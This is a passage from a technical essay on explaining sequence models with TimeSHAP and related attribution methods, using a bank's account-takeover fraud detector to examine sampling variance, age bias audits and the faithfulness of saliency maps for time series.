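| Events 1–2 | 0.094 | stop |

TimeSHAP would then treat the block and the four separate events as five players, which have 32 coalitions instead of 64. Pruning i events divides the number of coalitions by 2^(i−1), while the number of passes grows only in proportion to the length of the history. One flagged sequence in the takeover study had 286 events, and a tolerance of 0.025 left nine separate events and a block of 277. Another had 47 events, of which 11 stayed separate.

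The results for the 1,000 sequences show how the tolerance affects the amount of computation and the stability of the attributions. A pruned block counts as one event in the lengths. The last column gives the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs divided by their mean.

| Tolerance η | Median length | Longest sequence | Short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
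|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Bento and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.025 as a compromise between detail, running time and stability. Pruning at that tolerance did little for some sequences, since at least one still had 1,130 events to explain. They also offer TimeSHAP as a software package, which can use the model's hidden state if the user supplies it. They strongly recommend this for speed, presumably because the software then doesn't have to reprocess the old block for every coalition.

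Pruning assumes that a block with a small total contains nothing important. This is reasonable if the effects of old events fade, as in the toy model, but contributions can cancel out. If an old settings change adds 0.20 to the score and a later series of routine logins subtracts 0.19, the block's total of 0.01 is below the tolerance, and the explanation omits both effects. An analyst who suspects this can lower the tolerance or split the block by hand.

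Another way to reduce the computation is to divide the whole history into segments and give each segment a single attribution. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the segments in time series and found that the number of segments mattered more than how they were chosen. Segments of equal length did better than most elaborate alternatives. Equal segments give old events as much detail as recent ones, whereas TimeSHAP gives detailed attributions only for recent events.

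### Grouping the cells

Dividing credit among cells is harder because they far outnumber the events. TimeSHAP first prunes the old events and calculates attributions for the remaining events and for the features. It then selects the events and features whose absolute attributions exceed a second threshold, θ, which was 0.1 in the takeover study. Each cell that belongs to both a selected event and a selected feature becomes a separate player, and TimeSHAP combines the other cells into groups.

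Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a history of 60 events and 10 features, in which pruning combines the first 53 events and two events and three features pass the threshold:

| Group | Number of groups | Cells in each |
|---|---|---|
| A selected feature at a selected event | 6 | 1 |
| The other features of a selected event | 2 | 7 |
| A selected feature at the other recent events | 3 | 5 |
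| All other recent cells | 1 | 35 |
| Pruned events | 1 | 530 |

This leaves 13 players with 8,192 coalitions, few enough for an exact calculation. With E selected events and F selected features, the number of players is EF + E + F + 2.

TimeSHAP assumes, without proof, that the most important cells lie where important events and features meet. This selection can miss a feature that raises the score at one event and lowers it equally at another, because its total is close to zero. The explanation also consists of single cells and leftovers, which may not match the pattern that matters. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) similarly objects that TimeSHAP explains time points rather than units that combine several variables.

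### How far to trust a single explanation

A relative standard deviation of 0.98 means that the typical spread between runs is about as large as the attribution itself. Suppose an event's attribution averages 0.10 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.098. If the results follow a bell curve, about 15% of runs would give the event a negative attribution and another 15% would give it more than 0.20. Someone who ran TimeSHAP once could therefore conclude that the event made fraud look less likely, or that it was twice as important as it is, even though the model, the client and the score were the same.

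This calculation applies an average to one event, and many events probably have a much smaller spread. Dividing by the mean produces large values for attributions close to zero, which few people would act on anyway. Attributions for sequences short enough for exact calculation should not vary, provided that the software evaluates every coalition. Sampling is unnecessary when up to 14 players are left after pruning, but with 100 the smaller attributions deserve little confidence. The reported figures do not show how the spread differs between large and small attributions.

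Bento and colleagues argue that pruning is necessary because 32,000 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the total for a typical history. The fraction alone is weak evidence, because a small sample can still give an accurate estimate, as in a poll. The spread of 1.71 without pruning is better evidence. However, part of the improvement from pruning comes from making the task easier, since the method no longer has to divide credit within the old block.

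Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. This is consistent with Bento and colleagues' finding that using more than 32,000 samples took much more computation without significantly reducing the variance.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained a prediction about a person's income 250 times and found that almost all of the error was random variation, with very little systematic bias, so averaging several runs should bring the result closer to the true Shapley value. Under the square-root rule, averaging ten runs would reduce the relative standard deviation from 0.98 to about 0.31. The original KernelSHAP gives neither an uncertainty estimate nor guidance on how many samples to use, and Covert and Lee developed ways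 to provide both.

Their other improvement was paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with its complement, the set of players it leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary coalitions. The two-event example has two such differences, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The payment's attribution is half their sum, 0.45, and the settings change's attribution is half the difference between them, 0.30. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired sampling gives exact values when no more than two inputs interact at a time.

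Fumagalli and colleagues used the same result to build an estimator, OddSHAP, which had the best average rank among 11 methods on eight benchmarks. On two tasks with 60 inputs, its mean squared error was between a quarter and a sixteenth of LeverageSHAP's, an improved version of KernelSHAP. A bank that explains long histories today could probably get a smaller spread than TimeSHAP had in 2021 with the same amount of computation.

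Sampling also affects explanations of predictions made from ordinary tables. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions from the same trained model. On a set of 45,000 credit records, two runs for one neural network disagreed about the most important feature in 43% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same about 96% of the time. The researchers recommend treating a single run as one draw from a distribution. Their runs varied mainly because each one filled in absent features from a new random sample of 100 records. TimeSHAP avoids this variation by using one fixed average, but its choice of coalitions still varies.

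When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random baseline records with a small, fixed set of summary records, the runs agreed much more closely with each other but often moved further from the result based on all the training data. An explanation that is the same in every run can therefore still depend on a poor choice of baseline.

Feature attributions matter most in a search for bias, and pruning does not make them easier to compute. The 47-event sequence in the takeover study had more than 2,000 cells, so the model must have had at least 43 features. These form at least 2^43 (about 8.8 trillion) coalitions, of which TimeSHAP sampled up to 32,000. The published spread covers only event attributions, so it is unclear how much one client's attribution to age would change between runs. The high attribution that led Bento and colleagues to suspect a bias was an average over many flagged clients.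 Averaging largely cancels random errors, but not an error that all the explanations share, such as one caused by the baseline.

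## The account-takeover case: from an attribution to a finding of bias

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a recurrent model (a GRU) that looks for account takeovers in real banking data containing about 20 million events. On test data, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud (its recall) and wrongly flagged 0.89% of harmless cases.

Because fraud is rare, even a false positive rate below 1% can mean that most flagged cases are harmless. If one case in 1,000 were a takeover, 100,000 cases would include 100 takeovers. The model would catch about 80 of them and flag about 889 harmless cases, or about 11 for every takeover it caught. Even if one case in 100 were a takeover, about half of the flagged cases would be harmless. A small difference in false positive rates can therefore affect many people.

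### The findings about age

The general findings are averages over flagged sequences. The current event contributed 41% of the score, so an explanation of that event alone would have left out more than half of the score. Fraud analysts also treat many of the important events and features as signs of a takeover.

The client's age, however, had an average attribution of 0.090, among the highest of any feature. Bento and colleagues took this as a sign of possible discrimination, and a later bias audit found higher false positive rates for older clients.

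They do not report how large the disparity was. The overall rate of 0.89% is compatible with very different answers. Suppose that older clients account for a fifth of harmless cases:

| Older clients' false positive rate | Other clients' false positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.86% | 1.2 |
| 2.0% | 0.61% | 3.3 |
| 3.0% | 0.36% | 8.3 |

An auditor could truthfully report "higher false positive rates for older clients" in all three cases. A ratio of 1.2 might be a minor imbalance, or due to chance in a small sample, while a ratio of 8.3 would be a serious fault.

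### From 0.090 to a charge of bias

Anyone who concludes from the attribution that the detector is unjustifiably biased against older clients relies on five claims:

1. The attribution is faithful to the model.
2. The model uses age.
3. Age raises the scores of older clients.
4. As a result, the model flags harmless older clients more often than other harmless clients.
5. No real difference in risk justifies this.

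The attribution supports the claim that the model uses age, and the audit supports the claim that older clients get more false alarms. Neither shows that age causes the extra false alarms or that these alarms are unjustified.

### Whether the model uses age

The result is an average over many clients, so random sampling error is unlikely to explain it, but the choice of baseline could. The average is a more reasonable baseline for age than for most features, since a client of average age is ordinary. However, the Shapley calculation also includes the effect of age when other features are set to their average values, so unrealistic histories still influence the result.

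Correlated features make the size of the attribution hard to interpret. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can spread credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in a way that misleads people about the source of discrimination. For example, older clients have often held their accounts longer. One detector might rely entirely on age, and another on both age and how long the account has been open. Both could treat older clients equally badly, but age would have a smaller attribution in the second.

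An attribution of zero would not have shown that the model was unbiased either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the protected attribute is the square of another input and the model uses only that other input. The protected attribute gets an attribution of zero, but the model's scores still vary with it.

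The claim that the detector uses age is nevertheless well supported. If the detector ignored age, most of the explanations would have to share a large error to produce an average of 0.090 for it. The bank could confirm whether the detector uses age by changing the age in some histories and checking whether the scores change.

### Whether age raises older clients' scores

The average attribution to age over flagged clients does not show whose scores age raised. Suppose 60% of flagged clients are over 65, and age adds 0.15 to their scores and nothing to anyone else's. The average attribution is then 0.090. It would also be 0.090 if the 60% were under 25 instead. A detector might plausibly treat both groups as risky, and the average would not show this either.

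Explaining only flagged sequences can also exaggerate the role of age. Suppose every client would score 0.45 without the effect of age, age adds 0.10 for half of them and subtracts 0.10 for the rest, and the bank flags scores of 0.50 or more. The average attribution to age is zero across all clients but 0.10 across flagged clients, because the bank flags only clients whose age raised their score.

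This selection is reasonable for explaining the alarms, since those are the decisions that affect clients. It is less suitable for describing how the model treats an age group, because it leaves out the older clients whom the model scored but did not flag. The flagged clients also include both fraud victims and people who triggered a false alarm. If age had a high attribution mainly among the victims, it might be helping the model protect older people.

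The bank could examine this by plotting each client's attribution to age against the client's age, with separate plots for fraud victims, false alarms and clients who were not flagged. If attributions rise with age among clients who were not defrauded, that would support the claim that age raises older clients' scores. The attributions would still be relative to the baseline, so they would compare being 71 with being of average age, not with being 25.

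### Whether harmless older clients are flagged more

A higher score causes a false alarm only if it crosses the threshold, and other features may offset the effect of age. If age adds 0.08 to older clients' scores but their habit of using one familiar device subtracts 0.08, they may get no more false alarms than anyone else. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, describes the same effect mathematically. Positive and negative differences between groups can cancel when a model adds up the contributions, so the gap in outputs can be small even when the gaps in attributions are large.

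The audit is therefore much stronger evidence on this point than the attribution, because it compared actual errors and found the disparity that the researchers had suspected from the attribution.

However, the audit does not show that the model's use of age caused the disparity. Older clients might get more false alarms because they take longer trips, mistype passwords more often or share devices with relatives who help them. These explanations are hypothetical, but a comparison of error rates cannot rule them out. The attribution to age and the disparity by age are consistent with each other, so it is easy to overlook that nobody has tested the connection between them.

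### Whether a difference in risk justifies it

Bento and colleagues also describe age as a known indicator of fraud, so the attribution of 0.090 has two possible explanations. The model may have learned that criminals target older people, which would help it detect fraud, or it may overestimate the risk to older clients and raise unnecessary alarms about them. Both could be true, since a model can detect a real difference in risk and exaggerate it.

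The closest available figures concern a different kind of fraud, in which a criminal opens a new account with a stolen or invented identity. They come from *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Feedzai, the fraud-detection company that also published TimeSHAP. The paper introduced synthetic datasets modelled on real applications to a large bank. In the base dataset, 1.8% of applications from people over 50 were fraudulent, compared with 0.9% for other applicants. The models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag a legitimate older applicant as a legitimate younger one.

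Because of infra-marginality, the size of the gap in false positive rates depends on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the difference in overall risk. We therefore can't assume that a doubled risk justifies a doubled false positive rate and that the rest is bias. Jesus and colleagues also created datasets with other fraud rates. When both age groups had the same rate, many models became fairer. When older applicants had about five times the rate of younger ones, the disparity was about the same as in the base dataset, which surprised the researchers. A difference in risk therefore seems to explain part of the disparity, but there is no simple formula for how much.

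The reason for the higher risk may not carry over to takeovers. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters impersonate older people because banks give older applicants larger lines of credit, but someone who takes over an existing account does not choose an age to put on an application. *FairGBM* (2022), which also studied fraudulent account applications at a European bank, calls the relation between fraud and reported age "surprising but clear". This adds only weak support, because the two studies may have used overlapping data.

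A better test compares clients with similar scores. Suppose that 1,000 older and 1,000 younger clients score between 0.5 and 0.6, and that 50 of the older clients and 100 of the younger ones are fraud victims. The same score corresponds to half the risk for an older client, so the model overstates older clients' risk. If instead about 100 in each group were victims, the higher false positive rate could reflect a real difference in risk. This test is close to the standard that Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer.

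The test depends on accurate records of outcomes. Jesus and colleagues point out that a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected was a fraudster. A bank that blocks a payment has a similar problem, although it can ask the client whether the payment was genuine. If staff record every unanswered call as suspected fraud, and older clients answer less often, the records will exaggerate fraud against older people and make the model look more accurate than it is.

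### How a fixed trait disappears from view

An analyst who examined the same model at a different level of detail could have missed the role of age. A client's age is the same at every event in a short history, so the input contains many copies of it. Each copy may contribute very little even when their total contribution is large.

Suppose a history has ten events, and the client's age adds 0.012 to the score at each one. The amount of the latest payment adds 0.11, and the amounts at other events add nothing:

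| | Client's age | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attribution of a single cell | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| Attribution of the whole feature | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Age comes first in a list of features but looks negligible in a list of cells, where the payment amount is far ahead. An event-level explanation would not show age at all, because it combines all the features of each event into one number.

TimeSHAP's threshold of 0.1 for selecting cells also affects this, because both the event and the feature must exceed it. In the example, age passes at 0.12. If the latest event is the only one that passes, the explanation shows 0.012 for the client's age at that event and 0.108 for age at all other events combined. Similarly, in sequence B, one of the two flagged histories that Bento and colleagues examined in detail, age mattered mostly at events that the method had not selected as relevant.

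The average attribution to age, 0.090, is below the threshold of 0.1. For a flagged client with exactly this attribution, TimeSHAP would merge age with other unselected features, so the cell-level explanation would have no entry for it, even though age was among the most important features overall. A lower threshold would restore the entry, but it would also add cells and require more computation.

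Methods that remove one cell at a time can miss a fixed trait, because the trait is repeated at every event. If a detector adds 0.12 to the score when the client's age is above 65 at any of ten events, replacing one copy of the age changes nothing because the other nine remain. Each copy therefore appears to have no effect. The Shapley value avoids this error because it also averages over coalitions in which the other copies are absent, and it gives each copy 0.012. But an analyst still has to add up the ten values to see that age matters.

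Changing single copies also creates impossible clients, such as someone who is 71 on Monday and 45 on Wednesday. For age, sex and other traits that stay constant throughout a history, changing all copies together and reporting one attribution makes more sense. This is why the feature-level results were useful in the takeover study.

### Checks that would close the gaps

The most direct check is to compare error rates across age groups, using cases with known outcomes. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, a guide for banks, recommends calculating these rates for each protected group, with age divided into bands. For each band, a useful report would give the number of cases, along with the false positive rate and recall and their uncertainties.

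The amount of data matters because both fraud and false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate for older clients were 0.89%, a sample of 10,000 harmless cases could easily give a measured rate between 0.7% and 1.1% by chance. Recall is harder to measure. If the sample included 50 takeovers of older clients' accounts and the model caught 40 of them, the true recall could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. The uncertainty would be larger if many of the cases came from the same clients.

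The choice of threshold can also change the conclusion. Kamalaruban and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between men and women on one of the two datasets when they used a single threshold that produced five false alarms for every fraud caught. They did find a significant difference on that dataset when they set a separate threshold for each gender to produce the same ratio in both groups. The first comparison measures what clients experience if the bank uses one threshold for everyone, while the second measures how well the model could protect each group at the same ratio of false alarms to frauds caught.

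To find out whether age causes the alarms, the bank could take each older client whom the model wrongly flagged and replace the client's real age with a younger one at every event in the history. It would leave everything else unchanged and rerun the model from the first event. The share of flags that disappeared would measure the direct effect of age on false alarms. The bank could repeat the test with several younger ages to see whether the result depended on the age chosen.

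*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a check of this kind to single decisions in two standard datasets. In Adult, a set of American census records, 8.0% of decisions depended on protected attributes, but those attributes kept someone from advancing in only 0.90% of decisions. In COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments, the figures were 2.7% and 2.65%. An auditor should therefore count harmful changes separately from all changes. Membership of a disadvantaged group also predicted fairly poorly which decisions in Adult were affected (AUROC 0.672). Similarly, a disparity by age would not show that age caused a particular older client's false alarm.

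This check changes only the recorded age, so it misses any effect of other inputs that correlate with age. Retraining the model without age can show how much of the disparity remains. Because training involves randomness, the bank should compare several models trained with age and several trained without it. Kamalaruban and colleagues averaged ten training runs and found that removing gender did not reduce the bias, probably because other features served as proxies.

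The bank should keep clients' ages for the audit even if the model no longer uses them. Bizarro (2025), in *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, argues that removing protected attributes makes the problem worse because nobody can then measure bias. Bizarro, one of the researchers behind TimeSHAP, also calls a bias audit the first step in determining whether a system is unbiased, whereas the takeover study began with explanations.

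A newer approach is to explain the disparity itself. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) presents a method that tests whether a model meets a fairness criterion and, if it does not, divides the gap between groups among the features. For the takeover detector, this would show how much age contributed to the gap between older and younger clients. The original attribution showed how much age contributed to the scores of flagged clients, which is less relevant to bias.

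### False alarms and missed fraud

Reducing false alarms for older clients could leave them less protected. At account opening, false positives and false negatives mostly affect different parties. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) describes a false positive as a legitimate person who cannot open an account and a false negative as a financial loss for the bank. In a takeover, both errors can harm the same client. A detector that ignored age might block fewer of an older client's genuine payments but also fail to stop a thief.

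The harm of a missed takeover depends partly on who bears the loss. Thoelcke (2026), in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, explains that American federal rules protect customers whose money is stolen, but that those tricked into authorising a payment can be left with nothing. A takeover is normally theft, so an American victim has a better chance of reimbursement than someone caught by such a scam, but may still spend days without access to the money. Early detection is also valuable because it is often too late to intervene once the customer has sent the money, as PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) notes about scams.

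False alarms also vary in how much harm they do. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that blocking a payment for essential goods can have immediate and critical consequences, while blocking a luxury purchase is usually just inconvenient. The harm also depends on the bank's response. A text message asking the client to confirm a payment is a small burden for someone comfortable with text messages, but a frozen account can leave a person unable to buy food or medicine.

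Banks may have legal reasons to be cautious with older clients. Two lawyers, Gilfix and Gicqueau, argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of alerts and staff decisions may shape lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment. A bank that worries about such lawsuits might rather block too many payments from older clients than too few.

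One way to weigh the errors is to compare false alarms per fraud caught. If older clients had twice the fraud rate and twice the false positive rate of younger ones, with the same recall, both groups would have about the same number of false alarms per fraud caught. Older clients would face more interruptions but also receive more protection. With twice the fraud rate and three times the false positive rate, roughly the pattern in the account-opening data, they would have about 1.5 times as many false alarms per fraud caught, which would be harder to defend as extra protection.

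*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) gives an idea of how much fraud detection might be lost by reducing such a disparity. The researchers compared two automatic methods for choosing a model's settings, again using applications for bank accounts. One optimised only for the amount of fraud caught, while the other also optimised for equal false positive rates between age groups. On test data, the second method raised the ratio of the lowest group's false positive rate to the highest group's from 35% to 74%, but recall fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. On average, the fairer models approved 411 more accounts per month for legitimate older applicants.

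The dataset had over 500,000 applications across six months, and about 1% were fraudulent, or roughly 830 a month. The lower recall would mean missing about 37 more of these each month, or one for every 11 additional older applicants approved. If both kinds of model used the full 5% false positive rate the bank allowed, the fairer ones would also have rejected more legitimate younger applicants. These figures don't apply directly to takeovers, where some of the additional missed frauds could be thefts from older clients. A bank would need to measure recall by age, as well as false positive rates, before deciding whether a change had made older clients better off.

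## When the explanation itself misreads time

The suspicion about age in the takeover detector came from a TimeSHAP attribution, and it depends on that attribution being faithful to the model. Researchers have tested explanation methods for sequences on data or models built so that the right answer is known. In these tests, many methods credit the wrong event, or the right event but the wrong feature.

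### What faithfulness means for a sequence

An explanation of a sequence has to correctly identify which feature mattered and when. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as an explainer's ability to reflect the model's reasoning, so that someone could predict the model's output from the explanation. Being able to predict the output is too weak a test by itself, because an explanation that merely restated the output would pass.

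Researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the cells with the highest attributions and measuring how much the model's performance drops. But in a time series, neighbouring values carry much of the same information. If a heart rate of 140 at 10:05 triggers an alarm, replacing it with the 10:04 reading of 139 removes almost no information.

One solution is to replace every later reading of that feature too, but Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, point out that this favours methods that highlight early cells. In a series of 50 readings, highlighting the fifth replaces 46 values, while highlighting the 45th replaces six. They propose adding two versions of the test, one that stops replacing values once the real value has moved far enough from the first one replaced, and another that fixes the total number of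 values replaced. Different versions can lead to very different conclusions about which method is best.

Synthetic data avoid some of this, because the researchers decide where the signal is. But they still don't know which parts of it the model uses, and it may need only some of them, so a method that highlights half of the signal could be describing the model correctly.

### Why early events fade from a gradient

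In a recurrent model, an early event affects the score only through the hidden states in between. Its gradient, the sensitivity of the score to a small change in the event, is therefore a product with one factor per step. In the toy model, each factor is 0.5, so the gradient for an event ten steps back is about 0.001. This small value is correct because the toy model's hidden state retains almost nothing of the event.

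Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived the corresponding factor for an LSTM. If the network's recurrent weights are small enough for the other terms to die out, the factor is roughly

o × (1 − tanh²(c)) × f

Here f is the forget gate, the share of the memory the network keeps at this step, c is the memory's content, and o is the output gate, which controls how much of the memory the network reveals. None of the three parts can exceed 1. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, an event 50 steps back keeps at most about 0.5% of its gradient.

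A low forget gate also erases the event itself, so a small gradient can correctly indicate that the event has little influence. The tanh factor is more misleading. Suppose an early event writes a 3 into the memory. The network applies tanh to get 0.995, and the gradient is multiplied by 1 − tanh²(3), which is only 0.01. Changing the event slightly then has almost no effect on the output of tanh, but removing the event would lower it from 0.995 to 0. An early event that is strongly stored in memory can therefore appear to have little influence.

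Ismail and colleagues tested for this effect, which they call vanishing saliency, on synthetic data. They generated sequences of noise with 100 features and 100 steps and added a signal to one block of cells. They then compared an ordinary LSTM with one modified to draw directly on earlier inputs at every step, which gives the gradient a shorter route. An overlap of 1 in the table means that the map of gradients matches the signal perfectly.

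| Position of the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Modified LSTM: accuracy | Modified LSTM: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The most dramatic-looking result, for the early signal, is weak evidence because the ordinary LSTM was barely better than guessing. It had probably not learned to use the signal, so a blank map would be accurate. The middle signal is stronger evidence because the LSTM clearly used it and the map still failed to highlight it. Fading is not the only problem. A variant that pooled hidden states from all steps classified the early signal with 99.9% accuracy, but its overlap was 0.002, and it was just as low for the late signal.

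The same researchers also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Models trained on the rest period alone identified the task no better than chance, so the rest period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the cells that the LSTM's map ranked in the top 10% came from that period. Removing those top cells reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the top cells from the modified model's map reduced the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM had relied on cells that its own map ranked too low.

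### The right moment but the wrong feature

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues followed this with a broader test in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They created 70 synthetic datasets by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background series. Most datasets had 50 features and 50 time steps. They applied ten explanation methods to recurrent, convolutional and transformer models, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

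The methods often found the right time steps but rated nearly every feature there as important. For LSTMs, removing the cells that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells in random order. The deletion test was also unreliable, since the methods that caused the steepest drop in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall. When the researchers treated a whole series as an image and gave it to an image network, the maps picked out the right features, so the data did not cause the failure. The researchers left open the mathematical reason for it.

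This matters when looking for bias because every event includes the client's age. If a method correctly highlights a suspicious login but marks all of that login's features as important, age will look important even if the model doesn't use it.

The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the question of when from the question of which feature:

1. Compute an ordinary map of attributions.
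2. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up the changes. Repeat this for every step.
3. At each step whose total exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and again add up the changes in the map.
4. Multiply the step's total by the feature's total to get the attribution of the cell.

With plain gradients on a convolutional model, rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal was in a fixed place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. These gains are modest and require much more computation. If five of 50 time steps pass the threshold, a single explanation needs 300 additional maps.

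Later tests partly support this. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed windows from five real datasets near the start, middle or end of a longer input filled with noise. They then compared how an explanation method ranked the same cells in each position. On power-demand data, the agreement for one perturbation method was 0.94 for an LSTM, 0.48 for a convolutional model and 0.04 for a transformer, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The LSTM's high score does not show that its maps were faithful, because a map that simply gave more credit to later steps would produce the same ranking wherever the window was. The researchers did find that the latest steps still received more credit.

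Some methods that work backwards through the network can still detect a delayed cause. Leung and colleagues trained GRUs to change their prediction some time after a spike in one feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.42 at locating the spike and DeepLIFT scored 0.88. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, so it can register the effect of an event the network has firmly stored, even when that event's gradient is close to zero. The 2019 and 2020 findings are therefore a good reason to distrust plain gradients, but not to assume that every method fails in the same way.

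### Three models with two readings

Perturbation methods such as TimeSHAP do not depend on gradients, but they create artificial histories. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) isolates this problem with an example. Each model forecasts the next value of a series from two readings, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is normally δ times x₁.

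| Model | Forecast | Should x₁ get credit? | TimeSHAP's attribution to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | βx₂ | no | 0.00 |
| B | βx₂ + γx₁ | yes | 0.22 |
| C | βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) | no | 0.11 |

For model C, the data follow x₂ = δx₁ exactly, so the part in brackets is always zero and C makes the same forecasts as A on all realistic data. TimeSHAP still gives x₁ half as much credit in C as in B.

For example, let β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, and take the readings 2 and 1. Models A and C both forecast 1. To measure the contribution of x₁, a perturbation method might replace the 2 with an average of 0 and leave the second reading at 1. Model A still forecasts 1, but C now forecasts 1.5. The attribution therefore describes how C responds to a pair of readings that never occurs.

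Gradient methods made the same mistake, giving x₁ between 0.20 and 0.25 in model C. The paper also argues that SHAP methods in general confuse indirect influence with direct influence, but its own experiment does not support this for TimeSHAP. In model A, the first reading affects the forecast only through the second, and TimeSHAP correctly gave it 0.00.

A bank's data contain exact relations too. Suppose a detector's score includes the client's age at the latest event minus the age at the first event. For a history of a few days, this difference is almost always zero. If TimeSHAP switches off the first event, it replaces the age there with the average age. The difference is then no longer zero, and TimeSHAP attributes to the event an effect that no real client experiences. Switching off age at all events together, as Bento and colleagues did for the feature attributions in the takeover study,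 avoids this. But if the table also contained the year of birth, a record with only the age changed would still describe an impossible person.

### Which reading a bias check needs

A defender of TimeSHAP could reply that this is not an error. Model C's formula contains x₁ and model A's does not, so they are different models, and an explanation may rightly show a difference that appears only with unusual inputs. If a faulty data feed broke the relation between the readings, C's forecasts would change in a way that A's would not, which would matter to someone testing how a model handles bad data.

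This reply is correct about the formula, but a finding of bias concerns how a model treats people. If two detectors give every real client the same score, they block the same payments and raise the same false alarms. If one is unfair to older clients, so is the other, and an attribution that indicates bias in only one of them is misleading. A bias check therefore needs attributions based on histories that real clients could have.

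The missing features must still be filled in, and *GRAIL* distinguishes two ways to do this. Sampling a missing feature independently of the others isolates what the model uses, while sampling it to fit the features that are present also credits features for information they share. Suppose a detector uses only how long an account has been open. The second method also gives credit to the client's age, because older clients tend to have older accounts. That credit could help show that scores vary with age, but it would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the detector uses age.

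No single attribution can serve both purposes. The earlier check, in which the bank changes a client's age and reruns the model, tests only whether the model uses age. In that check, the bank must also change every field that restates age, such as the year of birth.

The July 2026 paper proposes a stricter rule, under which an input gets no credit if it adds nothing once all the other inputs are known. This handles model C correctly, but it would give zero credit to every copy of a fixed trait such as age, just as removing one copy at a time does. An auditor using this rule must first combine the copies into one input.

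### Realistic replacements and learned masks

Several methods try to avoid impossible histories by choosing better replacements. FIT, which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced, trains a second model to generate plausible values for the current event from the earlier ones. It then measures how much of the latest change in the prediction a feature can explain:

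importance = KL(new prediction, old prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction with only this feature known)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose an event raises the probability of fraud from 0.10 to 0.80, which is a KL of 1.36. If the model averages 0.70 when it is given only the new device and the other features are generated, the KL between that average and 0.80 is 0.03. The device therefore gets an importance of 1.36 − 0.03 = 1.34, allowing for rounding. If the average stays at 0.10 when the model is given only the amount, the amount gets zero.

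In a synthetic test with two hidden states, FIT scored only 0.171 on the combined measure of precision and recall, though this was about four times the best alternative's 0.041. The test also suits FIT's definition of importance. The outcome depended on one feature for as long as a state lasted, but the answer key labeled that feature important only when the state changed, which is what FIT is designed to detect. On simpler data with spikes, a basic method that replaced values with random draws from the real data scored higher than FIT (0.932 compared with 0.866).

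FIT measures only how an observation changes the prediction at the same time step, so it can miss a cause that takes effect later. Leung and colleagues' WinIT removes a feature over a stretch of time. To find the effect of Monday's value on Friday's prediction, it replaces the feature's values from Monday to Friday with generated ones, then does the same from Tuesday to Friday, and subtracts the second change in the prediction from the first. It averages these differences over a window of later predictions.

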